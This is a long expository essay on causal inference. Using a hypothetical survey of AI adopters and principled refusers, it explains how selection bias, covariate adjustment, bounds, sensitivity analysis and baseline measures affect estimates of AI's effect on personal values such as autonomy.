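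Separating former drinkers from never-drinkers doesn't settle whether moderate drinking protects the heart. *Alcohol and the vasculature* cites a study of 1.93 million adults in which former drinkers had a higher risk than never-drinkers of some outcomes, including death from any cause. With the two groups separated, moderate drinking was still associated with a lower cardiovascular risk. The review treats this as evidence of a protective effect, while Sallis and colleagues suspect that the apparent benefits of alcohol may be largely due to reverse causation. Removing the quitters can't show which view is right, because lifetime abstainers may have differed from drinkers before anyone had a drink. A survey of AI use that separated quitters from people who never started would still have principled refusers in the second group.

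### Why case-control studies are different

Someone defending the survey could point out that epidemiologists often condition on the outcome, and that it works. In a *case-control study*, they recruit people who have a disease and people who don't, then compare the two groups' past exposures.

It works because of the *odds ratio*, which compares the odds of an event in two groups. The odds are the number of people the event happens to divided by the number it doesn't happen to. *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* gives the formula as ad/bc, where a and b are the exposed and unexposed people with the outcome, and c and d are the exposed and unexposed people without it. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

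Suppose that 1,000 people value autonomy highly, another 1,000 don't, and AI has no effect on anyone. If values had nothing to do with who uses AI, half of each group might use it, and the odds ratio would be 1. Now suppose that 300 of the 500 would-be users in the high-autonomy group refuse on principle:

| | Use AI | Don't use AI |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | 200 | 800 |
| Low autonomy | 500 | 500 |

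The odds ratio is (200 × 500) / (800 × 500), or 0.25. A researcher doing a case-control study might interview everyone in the top row but only a tenth of the people in the bottom row, leaving 50 in each bottom cell. The odds ratio is then (200 × 50) / (800 × 50), which is still 0.25 because sampling divided both numbers in the bottom row by ten, and the tens cancel.

The case-control study therefore recovers the population's odds ratio exactly, but that odds ratio does not measure the effect of AI, which alone would give an odds ratio of 1. Sampling on the outcome shrinks both cells in a row by the same factor, so the odds ratio stays the same. Principled refusal moved 300 people from one column to the other within a row, and nothing cancels the resulting change in the odds ratio.

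Didelez and colleagues state the conditions under which a case-control odds ratio is causal. Given the outcome and the covariates, exposure must not affect who gets into the study. The covariates must also remove all confounding, and must be traits that the exposure can't have changed. Sampling on the outcome can satisfy the first condition but does nothing about confounding. In an example they reanalyze, women taking oestrogen as hormone replacement therapy had about twice the odds of a transient cerebral ischemia, a temporary shortage of blood to the brain, compared with women of the same age, smoking status and history of blood clots who had never had the therapy. The doubling is an effect of oestrogen only if nothing else influences both treatment and illness, and Didelez and colleagues acknowledge that socioeconomic background might.

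Values also usually vary by degree rather than being simply high or low. If the outcome is an autonomy score from 1 to 7, selecting participants by their score distorts the difference between users' and non-users' averages. Researchers can then generally test only whether AI use and the score are associated at all.

A case-control study doesn't prevent the bias caused by quitting either. Didelez and colleagues point out that such a study can't always ensure that the exposure came before the outcome. For example, a high level of homocysteine, a substance in the blood, might look like a cause of heart disease when diseased arteries had raised it. A researcher who recruited people with high autonomy scores and asked about their *current* use of AI would have the same problem, because their autonomy may have led some of them to quit.

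### When selection hides a real effect

So far selection has mostly exaggerated or invented an effect, but it can also hide one. If the selection gap and the effect on adopters have opposite signs, they offset each other, and if they are also the same size, the survey shows no difference between adopters and refusers. *The Experimental Ideal* makes this point about hospitals, where selection may be large enough to hide a real benefit completely.

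Selection is more likely to hide an effect on religion than one on autonomy. In Zheng and colleagues' studies, people who practised their religion more asked chatbots for moral advice more often, so people who ask would probably score higher on religious practice even without the advice. Suppose they would have scored 0.3 standard deviations higher than people who don't ask, and the advice lowered their scores by 0.3. The two groups would then score the same in a survey, and a researcher could report that chatbots don't affect religious practice. If the advice lowered their scores by only 0.2, the people who asked would still look more religious than the rest.

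For autonomy with the sharp cutoff, AI would have to raise adopters' scores by 1.81 standard deviations to close the gap, an implausibly large effect for any technology. If the gap were 0.18, a modest increase would close it. A finding of "no difference" is therefore harder to interpret than it looks. Kero and colleagues found similar self-direction among users and non-users, but so soon after ChatGPT's launch that the simplest explanation is little selection on that value and little effect. After several years of use, the same result could also mean that users had started out caring less about autonomy and AI had made them care more.

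## What covariate adjustment removes and what it leaves

An analyst using the autonomy survey would normally adjust the raw averages for covariates such as age, education and income.

### Comparing like with like

*Regression* fits an equation such as V1 = a + bA + cX to the whole sample. If V1 is later autonomy and X is years of education, c is the rise in V1 with each extra year of education, and b is the difference in V1 between adopters and refusers with the same education. *Matching* pairs each adopter with a refuser who has the same covariates and averages the differences in V1 within pairs.

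*Weighting* keeps everyone but counts some refusers more than others, so that refusers as a group have the same mix of covariates as adopters. Suppose 80 of 100 graduates use AI and 20 refuse, while 40 of 100 non-graduates use it and 60 refuse. If each refusing graduate counts as four people and each other refuser as two-thirds of a person, the weighted group of refusers has 80 graduates and 40 non-graduates, the same as the adopters.

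To estimate the effect on adopters, all three methods assume that, among people with the same X, refusal is unrelated to the values they would hold without AI (V1(0) is independent of A given X). Statisticians call this *no unmeasured confounding*, unconfoundedness, ignorability or selection on observables. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) describes treatment under this assumption as being as good as randomly assigned among people with the same covariates. This assumption is half of VanderWeele's definition of sufficient covariates. The other half is the same condition for V1(1), which an analyst needs to estimate the effect on refusers.

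Data can't confirm the assumption, because no dataset records what adopters' values would have been without AI. An analyst can check that the matched groups have the same average age, but that only shows that the matching worked for age.

The assumption is often reasonable for other non-adopters, but it contradicts the definition of a principled refuser unless X includes the values themselves.

The usual covariates also predict refusal poorly. When Ford and Ford used age, income, education and similar traits to predict who uses AI, their model had a pseudo R² of 0.135, where 0 means the covariates don't help and 1 means they predict perfectly. When they predicted which non-users had deliberately opted out, it was 0.066. Pseudo R² values from different samples aren't strictly comparable, but adjustment probably corrects better for how users differ from people who have never got round to using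 AI than for how they differ from people who reject it.

### How much of the gap remains

In the example where AI changes nobody's values and everyone more than one standard deviation above average on autonomy refuses it, adopters and refusers still differed by 1.81 standard deviations. How much of that gap would covariate adjustment remove?

A regression coefficient for a single variable is a covariance divided by a variance. The covariance between refusing and baseline autonomy is k = 0.242, the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. The variance of refusal is p(1 − p), where p = 0.159 is the share of people who refuse. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a coefficient of 1.81.

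Adjusting for X takes out of both quantities whatever X accounts for. If X explains a share R of the variance in baseline autonomy, the covariance falls to k(1 − R), and the variance of refusal falls by Rk². So

spurious gap = k(1 − R) / (p(1 − p) − Rk²)

The formula assumes that X and baseline autonomy are jointly normal, that the cutoff is strict, that X affects refusal only through autonomy, and that people's values do not change. The last column below uses the softer version of the example, with a correlation of 0.3 between autonomy and reluctance to use AI.

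| Share of baseline autonomy that X explains (R) | Spurious gap, strict cutoff | Spurious gap, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 1.59 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Age, education and income probably explain well under half of the variation in how much people value autonomy, so a real study would fall in the upper rows. Even if they explained half (R = 0.5), a regression under the strict cutoff would remove only about a third of the gap. If AI had lowered adopters' autonomy by 0.1, the regression estimate would be a drop of 1.26. To reduce the spurious part of that estimate to 0.1, X would have to explain 97% of the variation in baseline autonomy.

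The gap shrinks so slowly because the cutoff still operates among people with the same X. For example, among people whose age, education and income predict average autonomy, those with autonomy above 1 still refuse AI and those below 1 still adopt it.

Matching removes less of the gap than regression does. With R at 0.5, pairing every adopter with a refuser who has the same X leaves a gap of about 1.6, compared with 1.16 for regression. Regression gives most weight to values of X at which adopters and refusers are both common. Matching must pair every adopter, including those whose covariates predict little concern for autonomy, and the few refusers with such covariates care about autonomy far more than their covariates would suggest. Since matching targets the effect on adopters directly, 1.6 is the better guide to the gap that remains after adjustment.

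With the looser link between autonomy and refusal, adjustment removes a share of the gap close to R. This helps only a little, because the effects of interest may also be small. A spurious gap of 0.28 is still nearly three times as large as a real effect of 0.1.

These numbers support the weaker version of the objection, that the covariates surveys usually collect don't make the comparison valid. They give less support to the strong version, because the gap goes to zero as R approaches 1.

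### Controls that make the comparison worse

Not every survey question related to values is a suitable covariate for raising R. If the survey was taken after people started using AI, questions about current values and attitudes to AI are unsuitable, even though they are the two obvious candidates.

Adjusting for current values can remove the effect being measured, because current values are the outcome. Suppose the survey contains two autonomy questionnaires, and the analyst compares adopters with refusers on one while adjusting for the other. If both measure autonomy well, people who match on one will score about the same on the other. The difference will be close to zero whether AI changed autonomy by a whole standard deviation or not at all. Adjusting for a different current value, such as conformity, is a milder form of the same mistake, because AI may have changed conformity too.

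Adjusting for attitudes to AI can also mislead, because using a chatbot can change what a person thinks of chatbots. This is a problem even though attitudes seem to capture exactly what makes refusers different. Suppose that someone's warmth towards AI is the negative of their autonomy score, plus 0.5 if they use AI, because users get used to it. An adopter with a warmth of 0 then has an autonomy score of 0.5, while a refuser with the same warmth has a score of 0. A regression that adjusts for warmth would estimate that AI raises autonomy by 0.5, although in this example it has no effect on autonomy.

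Econometricians call such variables *bad controls*. The review *Causal Inference* traces the warning against treating them like ordinary covariates to Cochran in 1957 and Rosenbaum in 1984. Adjusting for them causes two kinds of error, which *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) separates algebraically. First, if AI changes people's values partly by changing their attitude to AI, holding attitude fixed removes a real part of the effect. The spurious 0.5 is the second kind of error, which appears even when AI has no effect on values.

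Leaving attitudes out has problems too. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026), a paper about studies that follow two groups over time, finds it hard to justify either including such a variable or dropping it. Including it is safe only if the treatment didn't affect it, and dropping it is safe only if it has no influence on how the outcome would have developed without treatment. Attitudes to AI probably fail both conditions. Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring attitudes before people start using AI, which a one-off survey can't do.

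The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) recommends against adjusting for variables measured after treatment as a general rule, though it says some are harmless and can even make an estimate more precise. The rule excludes some covariates that seem safe to adjust for, such as income. Chatbot use can't change a person's age, but it might well have changed their income by 2026, if it helped them get a promotion or made them lose their freelance work.

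Adjusting for a covariate can introduce bias even if it was measured before AI. Suppose that some people joined a programming club in 2022 because they had technical jobs, and others because they were independent-minded and liked building things themselves. Technical jobs later lead people to use AI, and independent-mindedness raises autonomy scores, but job type and independent-mindedness are unrelated in the wider population. Among club members, those without technical jobs mostly joined because they were independent-minded, so non-users score higher on autonomy than users. Adjusting for membership therefore creates a gap that wasn't there before. Statisticians call this *M-bias*, after the shape of its causal diagram. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* advises adjusting only for earlier variables that cause the treatment, the outcome or both, and club membership causes neither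 AI use nor autonomy scores.

### When no adopter resembles a refuser

Adjustment also requires *overlap*, meaning that at every level of the covariates X, the probability of using AI must be above 0 and below 1. If X includes baseline values, each set of baseline values must occur among both users and non-users.

Under the strict cutoff, everyone with baseline autonomy above 1 refuses AI and everyone below 1 uses it, so no adopter can be compared with a refuser who has the same baseline. Even if researchers had a perfect record of everyone's baseline autonomy, they couldn't match an adopter at 0.4 with a refuser at 0.4, because the population contains no such refuser.

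This seems to contradict the formula, which gives a spurious gap of zero when R is 1. The regression gets there by extrapolation, fitting a line to adopters below the cutoff, extending it to the refusers above, and checking whether they lie on it. In the example they do, because later autonomy equals baseline autonomy for everyone, which makes the relationship a straight line. On a real scale that stops at 7, many refusers would be bunched near the top, the true relationship would probably bend, and the regression would count the bend as an effect of AI. Researchers couldn't detect this mistake from the data, because there are no adopters above the cutoff from whom to estimate the relationship there.

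How much the lack of overlap limits a study depends on which group the researcher wants to estimate the effect for. To estimate the effect on adopters, the researcher needs non-users who resemble adopters, but they don't have to be refusers. A retired man who has never worked out how to open the app is a suitable comparison if his baseline values and other relevant traits are like those of some adopters. The researcher could drop the principled refusers and use only other non-adopters, provided the survey asked enough to distinguish the two groups.

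Estimating how AI would change the values of people who refuse it requires users who resemble them. Under the strict cutoff, no such users exist, so the comparison can't provide this estimate, and the strong version of the objection is right about this effect.

But if reluctance to use AI has a correlation of only 0.3 with autonomy, about a third of people two standard deviations above the average on autonomy refuse, as do about 5% of people two standard deviations below it. There are then both adopters and refusers at every level of autonomy, so overlap on autonomy holds. Overlap would fail only for people whose refusal is absolute, and only if the covariates X included whatever made their refusal absolute.

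A longer questionnaire might help answer the objection, but it would also make that last condition harder to meet. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) points out that adding covariates makes the assumption of no unmeasured confounding more plausible but overlap less plausible, because a rich enough set of covariates comes close to predicting who gets the treatment. An item such as "using AI is wrong even if it helps people" might capture exactly what separates a refuser from an adopter with the same autonomy score, but for that reason hardly any adopters would agree with it.

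The paper also considers strict overlap, which keeps the probability of treatment a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* explains the paper's result, strict overlap with many covariates requires the difference between the two groups' means, averaged over all the covariates, to be close to zero. Adopters and refusers who differed noticeably on many items of a long values questionnaire probably wouldn't meet this requirement.

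A common response to a lack of overlap is *trimming*, which drops people from regions of the data where adopters and non-adopters don't overlap. The estimate then applies only to the people who remain, and dropping refusers with no counterparts among adopters removes the people the objection was about. *A Survey on Causal Inference* (2020) also describes methods that remove covariates that predict treatment but are otherwise unrelated to the outcome. One example might be whether someone's employer happened to buy a chatbot licence. Adjusting for it makes adopters and non-adopters harder to match and doesn't correct for differences in their values.

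With a strict cutoff, someone at 0.99 and someone at 1.01 would have almost the same baseline autonomy, but only one would use AI, so any sizeable jump in later values at the cutoff would be an effect of AI. This comparison is called a *regression-discontinuity design*. Researchers use it when, for example, a college gives scholarships to everyone who scores above a certain mark in an exam. The design works there because the college sets the mark, publishes it, and decides by the recorded score.

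No rule sets a score above which people refuse AI. If there is a cutoff, researchers don't know where it is, and it probably differs from person to person. Measurement error would also hide it. If the cutoff were 1, some people who score 0.95 on a questionnaire would really be at 1.2 and refuse, while some who score 1.05 would really be at 0.8 and not refuse. The share of refusers would then rise smoothly with the measured score instead of jumping at the cutoff. Even a perfect version of the design would show the effect only for people right at the cutoff, who are neither typical adopters nor the most committed refusers.

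### Limits on the effect without removing the bias

Researchers can learn something about the effect without assuming that the selection gap is zero. The economist Charles Manski proposed finding the range of answers consistent with the data. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) explains the idea with Manski's example of a study of homeless people. Six months after the first interviews, the researchers can find only some of the people again. The rest might all have homes by then, or none of them might, and those two extremes limit the overall share who found a home.

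Adopters' values without AI are missing in the same way. In the autonomy survey, adopters averaged 5.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average without AI would also have to fall between 1 and 7, so the effect on them lies between 5 − 7 = −2 and 5 − 1 = +4. *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (2021) gives such worst-case bounds both for people who received a treatment and for the whole population. If half of adults use AI and non-users average 5.6, the average effect of AI on all adults lies between −3.3 and +2.7.

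That is half the range of −6 to +6 possible without any data. But, as Molinari shows, worst-case bounds on the average effect always include zero, so we can never tell from the data alone whether AI raises or lowers autonomy. As with the selection gap, a bigger survey wouldn't help. The method also needs an outcome with a minimum and a maximum. If the outcome has neither, as when it follows a bell curve, the bounds are infinitely wide.

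Narrowing the bounds requires an assumption, and one follows from the objection itself. If people refuse AI because they prize autonomy, then refusers would on average have valued autonomy at least as much as adopters even if nobody had used AI. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* (Manski and Pepper 2008) calls this kind of assumption *monotone treatment selection*. It is weaker than assuming no unmeasured confounding, under which the two groups' averages would have been equal, because it specifies only which group's average would have been higher.

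In the survey, non-users averaged 5.6, so under this assumption adopters would have averaged at most 5.6 without AI. They actually averaged 5.0, so AI lowered their autonomy by at most 0.6, the observed gap. The assumption puts no new limit on how much AI could have raised their autonomy, which is still up to 4 points. The range is now −0.6 to +4.

This result doesn't depend on overlap. Because we know the direction of the bias, we can use the observed gap as an upper limit on how much AI lowered autonomy. The limit is most useful when the gap is small. Under the strict cutoff it is 1.81 standard deviations, which is too loose to be of much use. But if refusers started out higher and a later survey finds them only 0.05 standard deviations ahead, AI can't have lowered adopters' autonomy by more than that.

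The limit holds only if we assume the right direction for the difference the groups would have had without AI, and that direction isn't always obvious. Kero and colleagues' German non-users cared more about conformity than users did, which one wouldn't expect if most of them were independent-minded. If most non-users are people who never got round to using AI, they might have valued autonomy *less* than adopters would have without AI, and the limit would fail. It is safer to apply the limit to refusers alone, or to compare people of the same age and education. For religion, the direction is probably reversed. If the people who asked chatbots for moral advice in Zheng and colleagues' studies would have been more religious anyway, the gap is an upper limit on how much the advice increased their religiosity.

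Manski and Pepper also describe an assumption that is easy to confuse with this one. *Monotone treatment response* says that a treatment never moves anyone's outcome in a given direction, for example that AI never makes anyone value autonomy more. Combining it with monotone selection narrows the range in the survey to between −0.6 and 0. Manski and Pepper had earlier used both kinds of assumption in *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling* to get fairly tight bounds on how schooling affects wages. There they could appeal to the idea that extra schooling doesn't reduce a person's wage. Nobody has comparable grounds for saying that AI can't make anyone value autonomy more, and assuming so would settle in advance much of what the study was meant to find out.

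### How strong the confounding would have to be

*Sensitivity analysis* starts from the adjusted estimate and asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn it. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, build on a formula for the bias from leaving a variable out of a regression:

bias = γ × δ

Here γ is the difference in outcome between people one unit apart on the missing variable but otherwise alike, and δ is the difference between the treatment groups on that variable after adjustment. In the autonomy example, the missing variable is baseline autonomy. With no covariates, δ is 1.81. Values don't change in this example, so γ is 1 and the bias, γδ, is 1.81. If values drifted so that a one-point difference at baseline shrank to 0.7 later, γ would be 0.7 and the bias would be 1.27.

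Cinelli and Hazlett propose that researchers report two numbers with every regression. The *robustness value* is the share of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome that a confounder would have to explain to account for the whole estimate. The second number is the share of the remaining variation in treatment that a confounder would have to explain in the worst case, where it explains all the remaining variation in the outcome.

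The gap of 1.81 is entirely spurious, yet its robustness value is 58%, which would normally be reassuring because few survey variables explain that much of the variation in another. The worst-case number is 44%, and baseline autonomy meets it exactly because it explains all of the variation in later autonomy and 44% of the variation in refusal. For the gap of 0.54 that arises with a correlation of 0.3, the robustness value is 18% and the worst-case number is about 4%. The worst-case number is the relevant one here because the confounder is the outcome measured at an earlier date.

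Researchers often judge such numbers by comparing the missing confounder with a variable they have measured. Cinelli and Hazlett use the example of a study of whether being injured in attacks on villages in Darfur changed people's attitudes to peace. The attackers singled out women for sexual violence but otherwise knew almost nothing about their victims, so one can argue that no confounder within a village was as closely related to injury as gender was. Cinelli and Hazlett show that these informal comparisons can mislead, and they derive a formal version, which is most useful when researchers have measured the main causes of treatment or outcome. A one-off survey of autonomy lacks these measurements. Even if its analyst showed that a confounder three times as strong as education wouldn't explain the gap, baseline autonomy might be thirty times as strong as education.

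Economists more often use a method that Emily Oster published in 2019. It uses a ratio, δ (unrelated to the δ in the formula above), that compares how strongly the unmeasured variables are related to treatment with how strongly the measured ones are. Researchers calculate how large this ratio would have to be to bring the effect to zero, and usually call a result robust if it would have to be above 1. In the autonomy example, the true ratio is exactly 1 whatever the value of R, because X and the unmeasured part of autonomy both affect refusal only through autonomy. So the gap, which is entirely spurious, falls exactly at the usual cutoff. An analyst who assumed that even a complete set of variables would leave some of the outcome unexplained would get a value above 1 and call the result robust.

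The method can also make a result look more robust than it is. In *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients*, Masten and Poirier (2022) prove that a ratio of 1 or less is always enough to make a reversed effect consistent with the data, even when bringing the effect to exactly zero would take a much larger ratio. They reanalyzed a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party. Bringing one of its estimates to zero would have required a ratio of −32, which looks extremely robust, but a ratio of 0.586 was enough to reverse its sign. For a claim such as "AI lowers autonomy", people mostly want to know the sign. Masten and Poirier recommend reporting the ratio that reverses the sign, and they find that assuming a limit on the size of the bias sometimes restores a robust result. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) warns that earlier methods of this type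 can also go wrong when the measured covariates are correlated with the missing variable, as age and education surely are with baseline autonomy.

Epidemiologists tend to report the *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. It applies to a risk ratio, the share of people with some outcome in one group divided by the share in the other. In the earlier case-control example, where AI had no effect, 800 of 1,300 non-users valued autonomy highly, compared with 200 of 700 users, for a risk ratio of 2.15. For a risk ratio RR above 1, the E-value is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), or 3.73 here. A confounder equally related to AI use and later autonomy would therefore need a risk ratio of at least 3.73 with each to explain the gap. But baseline autonomy is almost perfectly related to later autonomy, so a risk ratio of 2.15 with refusal is enough.

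## What values measured before AI use can correct

In the example where everyone above a cutoff refuses AI, the whole spurious gap comes from baseline autonomy, which researchers can measure. If the team behind the invented survey had questioned its 2,000 adults in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, it could now compare adopters and refusers who gave similar answers then. It could also skip this matching and compare how much each group's answers have changed since 2021.

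Comparing changes in values is the best reply to the strong version of the objection, which says that a refuser and an adopter with identical answers would still differ in some way the questions didn't cover. The comparison doesn't require the groups to be alike. If an unmeasured conviction raises refusers' autonomy scores by 0.4 points in both 2021 and 2026, subtracting one year's average from the other removes its effect. The objection therefore applies only if the two groups' values would have changed differently without AI.

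### Surveys with a baseline

For people who already use chatbots, a baseline can only come from a *panel survey* (one that questions the same people repeatedly) that asked about their values before late 2022. The Dutch LISS panel, the GESIS Panel in Germany and the New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study all asked about values before then. The panel also has to ask its members whether they use AI and, if they don't, why not. Without those reasons, researchers can't separate people who refuse AI on principle from other non-adopters.

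At least one large American panel records AI use. Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, surveyed 12,224 US residents in two waves spanning a year. Men, younger adults and people with more education and income were more likely to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots. So were Democratic-leaning people and people above the median in openness to experience, a personality trait. The gaps did not seem to be closing, and many seemed to be widening. Users therefore differ from non-users in psychological traits as well as demographics. Openness is not the same as autonomy, however, and a trait score can serve as a baseline only if the panel collected it before the person began using AI.

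A panel designed to study AI can exclude refusers from the start. IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends_Wave6* is the last questionnaire in a German research institute's six-wave study of US residents. It first asks whether people use language-based AI systems, including Siri and Alexa, and whether they are open to using them in the next couple of months. The survey ends for anyone who answers no to both. Excluding refusers matters less than it might seem for estimating AI's effect on adopters, because non-users who are open to AI are a better comparison group. Some of these open non-users will also start using AI between waves, which would give scores from before and after they started on any value the panel measured. People who already used AI at the first wave have no score from before they started.

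### Lord's paradox

Suppose a panel has both scores for everyone. *Baseline adjustment* compares the later values of adopters and refusers who had the same baseline score. Comparing changes, which economists call *difference-in-differences*, subtracts each person's baseline score from their later one and compares the group averages. If each gap is the adopters' average minus the refusers', the estimates are:

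effect from comparing changes = later gap − baseline gap

effect from baseline adjustment = later gap − b × baseline gap

Here b is the slope that measures, among people in the same group, how much higher someone scores later for each point higher they scored at baseline. Ding and Li (2019), in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment*, show that in a linear regression without other covariates, the two estimates differ only in b. When b is below 1, as it usually is, the two methods can give very different estimates.

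F. M. Lord published the classic case in 1967. A university weighs its students in September and again in June, and neither the men's average weight nor the women's has changed. One statistician concludes that there was no effect. Another compares men and women who weighed the same in September and finds that the men gained more.

People have argued about Lord's paradox ever since. Lord came to favour comparing changes, others favour baseline adjustment, and Judea Pearl held that both statisticians were right about different questions. Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, reject Pearl's answer. They argue that both methods can estimate the same effect but are prone to bias, usually in opposite directions.

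The same thing can happen with autonomy. Suppose refusers average 5.6 in both 2021 and 2026, adopters average 5.0 in both years, and b is 0.8. Comparing changes gives an effect of zero. But among people who scored 5.3 in 2021, adopters average 5.24 in 2026 and refusers average 5.36, so baseline adjustment gives an effect of −0.12.

Which estimate is right depends on why b is 0.8. One possibility is that nobody's values changed and the questionnaire is noisy. In that case, some of the adopters who scored 5.3 in 2021 scored above their true values by chance. Their 2026 scores therefore fall back towards 5.0, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*, and the 0.12 has nothing to do with AI. The other possibility is that the questionnaire is exact and people's values drift towards the population average. The 0.6-point gap should then have shrunk to 0.48 by 2026. It didn't, so the 0.12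 is an effect of AI.

### What noise and drift do to the estimates

A questionnaire's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. A reliability of 0.8 is respectable for a short questionnaire. With the strict cutoff, the baseline gap is 1.81 standard deviations. If AI has no effect, adjusting for a baseline score with this reliability still leaves a spurious gap of 0.56 standard deviations. The formula is the same as for any other covariate that explains 80% of baseline autonomy.

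Sorting people by autonomy removes much of the real variation within each group but none of the noise. Within either group, someone who scores a point higher is therefore really only 0.69 points higher on average, which is the slope. The adjustment subtracts 0.69 × 1.81, or 1.25, when it should subtract the whole 1.81, and the difference is the 0.56.

Comparing changes avoids this problem, because noise averages out in each group's mean. If values are perfectly stable, the gap is 1.81 in both years and the estimate is zero.

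If values aren't perfectly stable, comparing changes is biased in the opposite direction. Suppose later values equal 0.9 times baseline values plus random noise, whether or not people use AI. Refusers' average then falls from 1.53 to 1.37, while adopters' average rises from −0.29 to −0.26. Adopters' average has risen by 0.18 relative to refusers', so a researcher would wrongly conclude that AI makes people value autonomy more.

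The table gives the apparent effect of AI on autonomy in each case. The true effect is always zero.

| Later values | Comparing changes | Adjusting for an exact baseline | Adjusting for a baseline with reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to baseline values | 0 | 0 | −0.56 |
| 0.9 × baseline values, plus noise | +0.18 | 0 | −0.50 |

The zeros for an exact baseline depend on a straight-line relationship, since under a strict cutoff there is no overlap between the groups.

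These errors are smaller when values predict refusal only weakly. If autonomy and reluctance to use AI correlate at 0.3, the error of −0.50 becomes −0.10 and the error of +0.18 becomes +0.05.

Tennant and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated Lord's students with a true effect of 6.0 kg. Comparing changes gave 0.0 kg. Adjusting for exact September weights gave 6.0 kg, but adjusting for one noisy weighing gave 7.8 kg. They conclude that researchers should use change scores only in natural experiments, where exposure is unrelated to the baseline. That is too sweeping for values, because their simulated weights really did drift. If a low slope comes only from noise, comparing changes is the correct method.

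A researcher who can't tell noise from drift can report both estimates. Ding and Li prove that the true effect lies between them if either method's assumption holds. Comparing changes requires *parallel trends*, meaning that both groups' averages would have changed by the same amount without AI. Baseline adjustment requires that, among people with the same baseline score, refusal is unrelated to what their later values would have been without AI. The proof also requires b to be below 1 and one group to have consistently lower baseline scores, and a researcher can check both conditions in the data.

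Neither assumption holds in the bottom row of the table when the baseline is noisy, but the true effect of zero still lies between the two estimates, −0.50 and +0.18. Each point of baseline difference carries over as 0.9 points. Comparing changes subtracts too much (the full point), and adjusting for the noisy baseline subtracts too little (0.62). The true effect will lie between the two estimates as long as noise and drift towards the average are the only problems.

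### How stable values are

How much we can trust a comparison of changes depends on the size of the drift, and the evidence on values is encouraging but not precise enough. Several studies have used questionnaires based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values (which include self-direction and conformity) to survey the same adults years apart. They generally find that people stay in roughly the same order relative to one another, so someone who ranks high on self-direction tends to still rank high several years later. But a carry-over of 0.9 also keeps people in roughly the same order, and it was enough to produce the spurious 0.18.

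A correlation between two surveys can't separate drift in people's values from noise in the questionnaire. With a reliability of 0.8 and a carry-over of 0.9, autonomy scores from two surveys would have a correlation of 0.72. The correlation would be the same if values never changed and the reliability were 0.72, or if the questionnaire were exact and only 0.72 of each difference carried over. Comparing changes is right in the first of these two cases, where baseline adjustment is off by 0.74, but it is off by 0.51 in the second, where baseline adjustment is right.

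A third survey helps separate drift from noise, because only drift accumulates. If all the change between surveys is noise, the first and third surveys also have a correlation of 0.72. If it is all drift, their correlation falls to 0.52, and in the mixed case it is 0.65. Dividing 0.65 by 0.72 recovers the carry-over of 0.9. This works only if the surveys are evenly spaced and drift and reliability stay constant. All three surveys should also come from before people used AI, which is a good reason to prefer panels that started long before 2022.

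### Correcting with two noisy measures

Giving a second baseline questionnaire and averaging the two scores reduces the noise. If each score has a reliability of 0.8, averaging cuts the spurious gap from 0.56 to 0.33. In the simulation of Lord's students, averaging two weighings lowered the estimate from 7.8 kg to 7.0 kg, which was still a kilogram too high.

A *latent-variable model* can do better with the same two scores. It treats them as separate noisy readings of one underlying value. Because the noise in one reading is unrelated to the noise in the other, their covariance reflects only real variation in that value. In the example with a carry-over of 0.9, the covariance within each group between a baseline score and later autonomy is 0.505. An ordinary regression divides this by the variance of the baseline score, 0.811, which includes noise, and gives a slope of 0.62. Dividing instead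 by the covariance between the two baseline scores, 0.561, gives the true carry-over of 0.90 and reduces the spurious gap to zero.

The correction depends on the errors in the two questionnaires being unrelated. If someone fills in both on the same afternoon, their mood affects both sets of answers, and the model includes that effect in its estimate of their values. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 0.30 would remain. Using questionnaires from different years reduces this problem, although the person's values may have changed in between. The items also have to mean the same thing to refusers and adopters. After a year of public argument about chatbots, "I like to make my own decisions" may make a refuser think of AI and an adopter think of their boss.

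*Proximal causal inference* extends the idea to two proxies for a hidden confounder that need not be two versions of one questionnaire. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020) starts from the view that measured covariates are at best proxies for whatever causes the confounding. Liu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-Based Proximal Causal Inference*, give the example of HIV treatment studies, where doctors decide whom to treat partly by CD4 count, a blood test that gives an error-prone snapshot of the immune system. They also point out that earlier measurements of the outcome can make good proxies.

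The method needs one proxy on the treatment side, Z, and one on the outcome side, W. For autonomy, Z might be whether someone refused to have a smart speaker in 2019, and W might be their answer in 2021 to a question about whether children should learn to think for themselves. A researcher first regresses W on AI use and Z to predict each person's W, then regresses later autonomy on AI use and the predicted W. The coefficient on AI use in the second regression is the estimated effect. This works because AI use and Z can predict W only through the hidden value behind all of them, so the prediction leaves out the noise in W.

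Refusing the speaker (Z) may make someone more likely to refuse AI, and the belief about children (W) may affect later autonomy. However, refusing the speaker must have no further connection with later autonomy once the hidden value and AI use are held fixed. The belief about children must be unrelated to both AI use and refusing the speaker once the hidden value is held fixed. Both proxies must also reflect the hidden value, or the first regression will have no usable signal.

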